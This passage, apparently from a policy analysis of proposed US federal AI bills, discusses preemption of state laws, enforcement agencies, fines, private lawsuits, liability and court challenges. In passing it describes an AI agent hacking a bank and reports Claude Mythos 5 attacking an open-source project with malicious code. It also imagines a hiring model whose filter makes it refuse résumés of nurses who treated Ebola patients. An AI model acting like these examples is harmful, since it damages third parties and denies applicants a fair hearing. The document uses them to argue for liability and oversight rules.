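| State rule | Can the vendor or hospital comply after release? | Likely result under the June draft |
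|---|---|---|
| The hospital must tell applicants about the software | Yes | Survives |
| The hospital may not use the tool if it causes an unjustified disparate impact | Usually, by changing how it uses the scores | Probably survives |
| The vendor must test the tool for disparate impact before selling it | No | Probably blocked |
| The vendor must document the data it used for fine-tuning | Partly, but the rule is about training | Probably blocked |

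A state could get around the third result by requiring the test within 30 days after the sale. That would be perverse, because the vendor would then be testing the software on real nurses.

The same problem affects laws that few people in Congress want to block. Bullock's list also includes Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He thinks chatbot laws meant to protect children could also be at risk if companies can comply only by changing how they train a model.

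The July bill avoids most of this, because discrimination isn't one of its three areas. But it preserves state civil rights laws on the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release." Strictly speaking, this condition doesn't matter, because a law outside the three areas doesn't need preserving. However, a company could cite it as evidence that Congress wanted developers left alone, so Congress should remove the condition.

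### Why civil rights and environmental laws set floors

Most federal civil rights statutes let states go further. Title VII leaves state employment laws in force unless they require or permit something it forbids, and the Americans with Disabilities Act preserves state laws that give equal or greater protection. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a California law guaranteeing unpaid pregnancy leave, which Title VII didn't require, because Congress had set only a minimum. The Algorithmic Accountability Act likewise would not preempt state and local laws.

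One reason is that the states that had acted before Congress would not have accepted weaker protection. New York, for example, banned employment discrimination in 1945, nearly 20 years before Congress did. Federal enforcement also depends on the states. In places with their own civil rights agency, Title VII gives that agency the first chance to deal with a complaint.

The Clean Air Act similarly lets a state set stricter limits than the federal government does for a factory or power plant, because the people who breathe the smoke live nearby. But it bars every state except California from setting its own emissions standards for new cars, because manufacturers sell the same model nationwide. California needs a federal waiver for its standards, which other states can then copy.

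This distinction is useful for an AI law. A data center is a fixed site, and a hiring decision affects one applicant in one place, so both suit a federal floor. A frontier model is more like a car, because the developer trains it once and offers the same version in every state, which is a reasonable argument for a federal ceiling on safety duties. A waiver like California's would be a compromise, since companies would face at most two standards. But presidents have fought over California's waivers for years, and they would probably fight over an AI waiver too.

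If Congress chooses a ceiling for safety, it has to limit that ceiling to the safety title. Suppose a general section at the end of the statute blocked state rules on "any matter covered by this Act." In a bill that covered only safety, that wording would affect three state laws. With the discrimination and energy titles added, it could also preempt Colorado's notices to rejected applicants and Texas's questions for data centers. Civil rights groups would then lose the state laws that went further than the new federal discrimination title.

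### The dispute over uniformity

Industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with different state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA expects because companies would adopt AI faster, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. A narrow clause that overrode only frontier safety laws would produce very little of the claimed gain, because those laws bind a few developers and hardly affect a dentist or a bank deciding whether to buy AI software.

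CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those laws cover many subjects, so no company has to comply with 131 versions of the same rule. Only three laws cover frontier safety, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical.

The cost could still grow. Suppose each state with its own version adds $500,000 a year in paperwork. A developer that barely qualifies for the July bill's large tier spends about $333 million a year on AI. Three state laws would cost it $1.5 million a year, or less than 0.5% of its AI spending, but fifty would cost $25 million, or 7.5%. Even fifty laws would cost a developer in the very large tier at most 0.75% of its AI spending. Differing rules therefore burden smaller developers most, though the largest are usually the ones that can afford to lobby about them.

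Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after negotiators had tried to save it by shortening it to five years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose it. When the June draft appeared, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Rep. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter." Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

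Many of these critics fear that states will lose the power to protect people and get nothing in return. The sponsors won some of them over by narrowing the clause. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI auditing group AVERI, had concerns about the June draft but praised the July bill's narrower preemption in a statement on Capitol Releases. Groups like these evidently care more about how much state law the bill preempts than about whether it preempts any.

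Bullock makes the most careful case against the June draft. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, because it would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards that no state can match. xAI, for instance, can satisfy California's law with a safety framework he describes as barebones. But he concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He expects AI risks to become harder to deny, and states to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. The draft would block those laws, and because Congress acts much more slowly than the states, the country could be stuck with the rules of 2026.

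The ban's three-year limit may not help supporters answer this objection much, because three years is a long time in AI and companies would have every reason to press for a renewal. Supporters can better answer that having no federal law also does harm. Bullock himself points to June 12, when the administration used export controls in a way that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, and the company had no established procedure for contesting the decision. A statute would at least have set out how the government could do this.

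He objects to the breadth of the June clause and would accept "one-to-one preemption," in which a federal audit rule replaces state audit rules and nothing else. The July bill comes close to that, but its ban is permanent, so a state could never strengthen its reporting rules after a disaster, even if Congress did nothing. The November floor removes that problem but keeps most of the differences between state laws that companies complain about. CCIA's members would have little reason to support it unless the bill also let one report satisfy every state.

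### The December 2025 order in court

The administration has not yet won a ruling that federal law preempts a state AI law. It lost its clearest chance when Colorado replaced its 2024 law before any court decided the challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

The Justice Department also backed xAI in a case over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn pictures of people into realistic nudes (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend it, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state" (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI has appealed.

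That case can't settle whether the order has any force against state laws. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists free speech as xAI's only legal theory, and the judge relied mainly on the company's delay. xAI asked the court for relief nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect.

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reports. A policy statement is also weak support for preemption because it doesn't have the force of law. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar claim that the Food and Drug Administration made in the introduction to a drug-labeling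 rule.

States therefore have good reason to keep enforcing their laws, but a threatened lawsuit can make a legislature weaken a bill before any judge rules on it. If Congress wants to prevent that, it could state in the statute that no agency may preempt state AI laws without express authority.

### The gap between state and federal rules

A preemption clause can take effect the day the president signs the bill, but new federal duties take time to set up. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no delayed start. The timetable below assumes that Congress passes the July text on July 1, 2027, and that the first independent verification organization (IVO) gets its license in mid-2028.

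| Date | State frontier duties | Federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Blocked | Large developers don't yet need a framework or an audit |
| December 28, 2027 | Blocked | The Under Secretary's rules are due |
| July 1, 2028 | Blocked | Large developers must have a framework and hire an auditor |
| Mid-2029 | Blocked | Very large developers must have an IVO |

For a year, neither the states nor the federal government could make a developer publish or follow a safety framework. The leading developers would probably leave their frameworks online, since several published them before any law required it, but none would face a penalty for ignoring its own.

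The federal rules could also come late, because the bill authorizes no general funding for the office that must write them and a president who disliked the law could leave the Under Secretary's post empty. The June draft would have had a similar gap. Its three-year ban would start at enactment, so a third of it could pass before the first IVO audit.

Congress could link each state duty to its federal replacement. For example, California's framework rule would stop applying to a developer only once that developer had published a framework that meets the federal minimum. This would give companies that want relief from state law a reason to comply early. If a court or the administration suspended the federal duty, the state duty would resume. States should also keep the power to punish violations committed before the federal duty replaced the state one.

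Companies would object that they might have to follow state rules for one duty and federal rules for another during the changeover. That would be inconvenient for a year or so but add little to their costs, because they already comply with the state rules.

### A savings clause for each title

The safety title needs the most careful wording, because it is the only one that would take power from the states. A narrow ceiling could read as follows:

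> As long as a frontier developer complies with a duty under this title to publish a framework, undergo an audit or report an incident, no State may enforce a duty of the same kind against that developer. This title does not affect any other State law, including laws on retaliation, negligence, product liability and the release or use of models, and it implies no broader preemption.

The opening words would close the timing gap, and the last few would make it harder to repeat the argument that succeeded in *Geier*. Federal law would still preempt a state rule if it were impossible to comply with both. Congress could turn this into the November floor by adding "unless the State duty is more protective" and listing what counts as more protective.

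The discrimination title could use a floor modeled on the disabilities statute:

> Nothing in this Act limits a Federal, State or local law that gives people equal or greater protection from discrimination, including a law that requires a developer to test or document a system before selling it.

The words "this Act" matter because if the clause covered only "this title," a developer could argue that the safety title still blocked a state's testing rule. The mention of developers would also settle the dispute over laws like Colorado's.

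The energy title could let states ask for more without making operators report the same figures twice:

> Nothing in this Act prevents a State or local government from requiring more information about a data center or from regulating its use of land, water or electricity. An operator may answer a State's request for a figure already reported under this title by sending a copy of the federal report.

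This clause would need one exception. If the federal government publishes the electricity used to train each model only as a range, and only a year after release, a state could defeat the purpose of those limits by publishing the exact figure immediately. Congress could let states receive the exact figure in confidence but bar them from publishing it sooner or in more detail than the federal government does.

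## Choosing who enforces the law and how it survives in court

Keeping state laws in force would also give the public some protection if federal enforcement failed. That could easily happen, because several agencies that would enforce an AI law have recently lost staff, leaders or both, and companies would probably challenge the law in court as soon as it passed.

### An enforcer for each title

Existing agencies could do most of the work, but each would need something new from Congress.

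| Subject | Best-placed agency | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Commerce Department, with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the tester | Power to compel developers; secure funding |
| Hiring | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Power to write binding rules under Title VII |
| Housing | Department of Housing and Urban Development | A disparate impact test in the text of the statute |
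| Credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The same |
| Software vendors | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Authority over banks and most nonprofits |
| Energy statistics | Energy Information Administration (EIA) | A mandatory survey |
| Public reports on sites | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A duty for operators to report |

The gap in the FTC's authority over nonprofits matters because many hospitals are nonprofits. The AI Civil Rights Act relies heavily on the FTC, so a drafter who borrows from the act should check that the FTC has authority over every deployer the new bill covers.

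A vendor might sell the same scoring model to employers, landlords and lenders. If three agencies each examined it, they would duplicate work and might reach different conclusions. Instead, the FTC could test the model once, and the other agencies could judge whether each customer had a good reason for using it. For example, a lender may be able to justify weighing an applicant's debts even if a supermarket hiring cashiers can't.

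EPA, rather than EIA, should enforce the public energy reporting requirement, because EPA already has inspectors and EIA's survey depends on companies' trust. EIA would only need to tell the Justice Department which companies had failed to file.

All of these agencies would need more people. In fiscal year 2024, the EEOC had a budget of about $455 million, received 88,531 new complaints and filed about 110 lawsuits, or about one for every 800 complaints. EIA lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 employees in 2025. The administration also tried that year to cut the consumer bureau from about 1,700 employees to about 200, which led to a long court fight.

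### CAISI and the new Under Secretary

CAISI has the most relevant expertise, but its position is the least secure because Congress never wrote its mission into law. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, but a Commerce Secretary can still change its mission with a memo.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration first picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it, then chose Chris Fall in late April 2026. Fall resigned in July (Mitchell (2026), *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*), and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The Senate had confirmed Raman in May to the combined post of NIST director and Commerce under secretary (Edwards (2026), *Arvind Raman Confirmed as Commerce Under Secretary for Standards & Technology*), so CAISI's acting head also runs a much larger agency.

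The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. It also proposed $100 million a year for the center, enough for 250 people if each cost $400,000 in salary, computing and overhead. The July FRONTIER Act drops this support and doesn't mention CAISI, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

A separate bill could make the arrangement more confusing. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department by statute, working through the under secretary responsible for standards. In a later version, the committee gave the department three months to appoint a director. If Congress passed both bills, one under secretary would oversee the testers and another would have the power to act on their results. The new center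 should report to whoever enforces the safety title.

The July bill lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without Senate confirmation. Trahan's November revision would require confirmation, as for the department's other under secretaries. Senators could then question a nominee about technical knowledge and ties to AI companies. Confirmation would also remove a constitutional objection. The Appointments Clause lets a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, and in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) the Supreme Court put members of a health panel in that category because the health secretary could fire them and review their recommendations. The July bill doesn't clearly let the Commerce Secretary review the Under Secretary's rules, so a developer could challenge those rules by arguing that the Under Secretary was appointed unlawfully.

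Senate confirmation takes time, though, and the bill calls for the main rules within 180 days. Congress should let a named career official start writing them while the post is vacant.

### The case for a single AI agency

A single agency could pay engineers properly, give a vendor one set of instructions and build up experience that CAISI, the EEOC and EPA would each struggle to build up alone. An agency dedicated to AI would also find it harder to neglect the subject than the EEOC, which can let software cases wait because it has tens of thousands of other complaints.

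But most of the expertise an AI law needs is in fields other than AI. Deciding whether a hiring test is job-related takes employment lawyers and statisticians, and checking a cooling tower's water use takes inspectors who can read meters. A new agency would have to hire these people away from agencies that already have too few. It would also need at least a year or two to find an office, staff and leaders, and until then companies could reasonably say they had no one to report to.

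Recent evidence only weakly supports the common argument that dividing the work makes political interference harder, since a president would have to influence several agencies instead of one. The April 2025 order against disparate impact applied to every federal agency at once, and most of them complied within a year.

Separate agencies can also issue conflicting orders. Suppose the EEOC told a hospital to stop using a model that refuses to read the résumés of nurses who treated Ebola patients, while Commerce insisted that the developer keep the filter that causes the refusals. The statute could settle this by giving Commerce the final decision on the filter and the EEOC the final decision on how the hospital treats the applicants.

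The better choice is to keep the existing agencies and fund a shared technical staff at CAISI. The EEOC, for example, could borrow five engineers for a case against a vendor. Congress should give that staff its own budget line, because otherwise weapons testing will take priority over helping the agencies.

### What a 30-day breach would cost

A company that broke the FRONTIER Act's reporting, audit or assessment duties could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. Violating an emergency order would raise the maximum to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The fine for operating without a current registration is $10,000 a day. The table compares these fines with the annual revenue of two invented companies, a frontier lab with $50 billion and a startup with $90 million.

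| Violation lasting 30 days | Maximum fine | Share of the lab's revenue | Share of the startup's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registration | $300,000 | 0.0006% | 0.3% |
| No safety framework | $30 million | 0.06% | 33% |
| Defying an emergency order | $300 million | 0.6% | 333% |

The lab would earn the $30 million back in a little over five hours, but that is still far more than the states can demand. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the three state frontier laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million, while the June draft had the same daily maximum as the July bill. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for this lab.

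A flat fine is too low to deter the largest companies but could ruin a small one. Congress could set the maximum at $1 million a day or 10% of the company's average daily revenue, whichever is higher. The lab would then face up to $411 million for a missing framework. The statute should also require judges to consider the company's size, whether it tried to comply, and the danger, because the July bill lists no factors for setting the fine.

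Even the larger fine might not stop a company from defying an emergency order. If the suspended model earned $25 billion a year, keeping it running for 30 days would bring in about $2.1 billion, seven times the maximum fine of $300 million. The bill deals with this mainly through court orders and prison terms. A court must order compliance once the government proves a violation, and anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison may deter executives who would otherwise risk a fine because shareholders would bear it.

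The government would have to sue in federal court to collect any of these fines. That is slower than letting an agency impose them, but it makes the law less vulnerable to legal challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant was entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought civil penalties for fraud. Drafters of the other two titles should also require the government to sue for fines.

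### State attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general sue under its reporting, audit and assessment provisions if they opt in to receive the relevant federal reports. They can seek the same fines as the Justice Department, but they can't enforce an emergency order.

State lawsuits would help if the federal government lost interest in enforcing the law, but the bill gives the Justice Department an easy way to stop them. If the department files its own case over the same violations, a court must pause the state's case. The state can continue only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An Attorney General friendly to a developer could therefore sue it, settle for $10,000 and prevent a state from seeking $30 million. Congress should require a judge to approve any settlement after hearing the state's objections, and let the state case resume if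 the federal one makes no progress for six months.

States are already suing AI companies, even without a federal AI statute. In September 2026, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A company opposed to the FRONTIER Act's fines might find such an order much worse.

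### Why private suits divide the two sides

Civil rights groups want people to be able to sue under the law because they can't count on the government to enforce it. Their argument became much stronger in 2025, when the EEOC closed disparate impact complaints. But a right to sue helps people only if they can find a lawyer to take their case.

The supermarket's software selected 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women for interviews. At the men's rate, 30 more women would have had interviews. If one interview in five led to a job, and each lost job was worth $15,000 in back pay, the women lost $90,000 in total. A statistical expert could cost more than that. On the same assumptions, a national chain that denied women 1,000 interviews would owe about $3 million, enough to interest a lawyer if the women can sue together. Under Title VII, employers that lose must usually pay the winner's legal fees,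 but compensation for disparate impact is limited to items such as back pay.

Companies can use individual arbitration agreements to block group claims. Congress could ban those agreements for AI discrimination claims, as it did for sexual harassment and assault claims in 2022.

Business groups fear that lawyers will use minor violations to force large settlements. Their best example is Illinois's biometric privacy law, which allows $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless one. White Castle, a hamburger chain, scanned employees' fingerprints without the required consent. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan was a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

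A federal law can avoid this by letting people recover actual losses and legal fees, but no fixed sum for each violation. The Constitution also limits suits over paperwork violations. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses seek damages over the false flags. A rejected applicant who never received a notice about the software would likewise need to show real harm, such as losing the chance to correct a false record.

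The right to sue can differ across the three titles. The discrimination title should let people sue because its violations have identifiable victims. Missing safety documents usually injure no one until something goes badly wrong, so public enforcement makes more sense for the safety title, with ordinary injury suits available after a disaster. For energy reports, Congress could borrow from the Clean Water Act, which lets affected residents sue over violations. A resident near a data center could then ask a court to make the operator publish its water use, without seeking damages.

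### The liability bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems like other products. An injured person could sue the developer over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, and for some claims would not have to prove carelessness. This right to sue would be federal, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

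The bill generally makes the developer pay, with exceptions that matter for small vendors. Suppose a hospital uses triage software from a 12-person firm, a defect makes the software miss a heart attack, and the patient's family wins $3 million.

| Situation | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| The firm is solvent and within the court's reach | The firm; the hospital can ask the court to drop it from the case |
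| The firm is bankrupt | The hospital, which can try to recover the money from the firm |
| The hospital substantially changed the software | The hospital can be liable as a developer |
| The hospital deliberately used it for something it wasn't meant to do | The hospital can be liable as a developer |

The right to recover money from a bankrupt firm is worth very little, so hospitals would have a reason to buy from large vendors or insist on insurance. That protects patients but makes it harder for small vendors to compete. Congress could instead require vendors of high-risk tools to carry insurance, which would let a hospital choose a small firm without guessing at its finances. The bill also prevents developers from using contracts to make deployers waive their rights, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, so a vendor could not enforce a hospital's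 promise never to sue.

Trahan's CLAIM Act, a House draft from October 2026, focuses on third parties and would make it easier for them to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). One such third party is the maintainer of the software project that Claude Mythos 5 attacked, who never agreed to Anthropic's terms. The maintainer might struggle to win under ordinary negligence law, because courts often refuse claims for purely financial losses, and a week spent removing malicious code causes no physical injury. Any third-party liability law should state whether it covers such losses.

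Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal liability normally depends on what a person intended or knew. If an agent breaks into a bank after its operator told it to "find the account details," a jury could examine what the operator expected. The jury would find it much harder to determine what the developer's employees knew about one agent among millions, so how the bill treats their state of mind matters a great deal.

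Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Some developers are also seeking protection from lawsuits. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit suits over harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, provided the developer hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Under that rule, a family whose relative died because of a developer's ordinary carelessness could get nothing from the developer if it had published those reports.

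Liability may have a better chance in the new Congress. Democrats won control of both chambers and were preparing bills on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed.

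A Senate draft pairs a duty of care with preemption of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the government alone could enforce the federal duty, and the preemption clause covered state injury claims, victims could have fewer rights than they do now. The drafter should expressly preserve those claims.

### Required reports and free speech

All three titles require companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are most tolerant of requirements to disclose facts. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far *Zauderer* applies beyond advertising.

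The federal appeals court covering California has made it much harder for laws to require companies to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and the state settled the following year. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. Companies had to give those assessments to the state only on request, so a court may still block a reporting requirement that keeps the reports confidential.

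The energy title is in the strongest legal position because it covers measurements, such as gallons of water used, rather than opinions. A dispute over two California climate laws provisionally supports this distinction. In November 2025, the appeals court paused a law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks while it considered a challenge, but it refused to pause SB 253, which requires them to report emissions.

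Selection rates in hiring are also facts. A requirement that a company give its opinion on whether its software is "likely to cause harm" is more vulnerable in court, so the law's discrimination title should ask for the test results and let the regulator draw the conclusion.

The safety title is at more risk in court because it requires a framework explaining how a developer judges catastrophic danger. The government has good arguments for it. Helping someone build a biological weapon is a narrower and less political subject than hate speech, and preventing it is about as important as a government interest can be. Drafters can reduce the risk by requiring specific facts, such as which tests the developer ran and what they found. Congress should also hold hearings and record why voluntary disclosure has failed, because a court applying a strict test will look for that evidence.

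### Equal protection and disparate impact

Opponents argue that a disparate impact rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes employers think about race. The Supreme Court has never struck down Title VII's disparate impact test on that ground. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court upheld the test for housing but warned that it could raise serious constitutional questions if it led to quotas. The Court required challengers to show that a particular policy caused the disparity and preferred remedies that don't use race.

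Later rulings make the warning more important. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) the Court rejected race-conscious college admissions, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) it held unanimously that Title VII protects majority-group workers on the same terms as everyone else. An employer that added points to Black applicants' scores to close a gap would invite a lawsuit from the white applicants it rejected.

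The AI Civil Rights Act is more vulnerable in court than Title VII because it lets a party alleging discrimination skip the step of identifying the harmful practice. Congress can keep that rule for software that nobody outside the company can inspect, but should drop it once the company gives the other party enough access to find the cause. Congress should also limit any diversity exemption to outreach, such as advertising a job more widely, and never exempt the scoring of applicants. The Justice Department attacked Colorado's 2024 law partly because it restricted discrimination while exempting software used to increase diversity.

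### How much Congress can leave to agencies

Companies may also argue that Congress has handed its lawmaking power to an agency, but courts rarely accept that argument. Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle." In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program by six votes to three, although the statute set no limit on how much money the agency could raise. The FRONTIER Act's instructions on frameworks and thresholds are at least as specific as that statute's.

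A greater danger is that judges will read an agency's powers narrowly. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency fill in details. The FRONTIER Act grants that power for safety frameworks and auditor licensing, but not for defining "loss of control," which triggers a report within 72 hours. Because the Under Secretary has no general power to write rules, judges could define the term differently, and a developer might not know for years which incidents it had to report. Congress should define the term or expressly let the Under Secretary define it.

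Courts are also skeptical when an agency claims a sweeping new power based on old or vague wording. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law that never mentions tariffs. The power to suspend an AI model could affect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the law should grant it explicitly, as the FRONTIER Act does, rather than leave an agency to infer it from a general instruction to "promote AI safety."

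### Presidential control of commissions

Congress could once make an enforcer independent by creating a commission with members from both parties and barring the president from firing them without good cause. The Supreme Court upheld this for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

The Supreme Court has greatly weakened that protection. In *Seila Law* (2020) it held that the president could fire the consumer bureau's single director at will. In 2025 it let President Trump keep members of two labor boards out of office while they challenged their removal. It then did the same with FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter and agreed to reconsider the 1935 ruling. A drafter should assume that a president can replace the members of any commission that enforces an AI law.

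Firing members can stop a commission from working even if nobody changes its policies. The EEOC lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, and couldn't issue major new guidance until it regained one in October. Congress could let career staff keep filing routine cases during a vacancy, and could require agencies to publish how many complaints they close without investigation.

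But the law is better protected if state attorneys general and individuals, such as rejected job applicants, can enforce it too, since they don't work for the president. Mandatory deadlines for agency rules also help, because a company or advocacy group harmed by a missed deadline can ask a court to order the agency to write the rule.

### If a court strikes down one part

Severability determines whether the rest of a statute survives when a court finds one provision unconstitutional. Courts usually try to save the rest. In *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court removed the job protection of the consumer bureau's director and left the bureau running. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it threw out an entire federal law on sports betting after concluding that Congress wouldn't have wanted the remaining parts to stand alone.

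The July FRONTIER Act has no severability clause, but a court that struck down one provision would probably still leave most of the Act in force. That could be harmful if the court struck down the duty to publish safety frameworks and kept the preemption clause, because developers would then owe that duty to neither the federal government nor the states. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive review.

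The emergency power has a similar problem. If a court struck it down but left the clause that rules out any other federal action against an imminent catastrophic risk, no official could act. Evaluators should also lose their immunity from lawsuits if a court ends the system of federal licensing and oversight that justifies it.

An ordinary severability clause would keep all these leftovers. A better one would identify the provisions that have to stand or fall together:

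> If a court holds part of this Act invalid, the rest remains in force, except that:
>
> (1) while a court order prevents enforcement of a federal duty against a developer, this Act does not preempt a State duty on the same subject as applied to that developer;
>
> (2) if the emergency power is invalid, the clause making it the only federal power of its kind has no effect;
>
> (3) if the licensing system for evaluators is invalid, their immunity does not apply to later assessments; and
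>
> (4) if a company cannot be required to publish a report, it must file the report with the agency in confidence, unless the court also forbids that.

The words "as applied to that developer" matter because of *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which generally stops federal judges from blocking a policy for people who aren't part of the case. If xAI won an order protecting only itself, California could apply its own law to xAI while OpenAI remained under the federal one.

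The discrimination title also needs separate provisions for race, sex, age and disability. Courts apply a much stricter constitutional standard to government action based on race than to action based on age, so a court might strike down the disparate impact test for race but uphold the one for age. If a single sentence covers every trait, the company will argue that the court must strike down the whole test. Separate provisions would give the 58-year-old applicant a better chance of keeping her claim.
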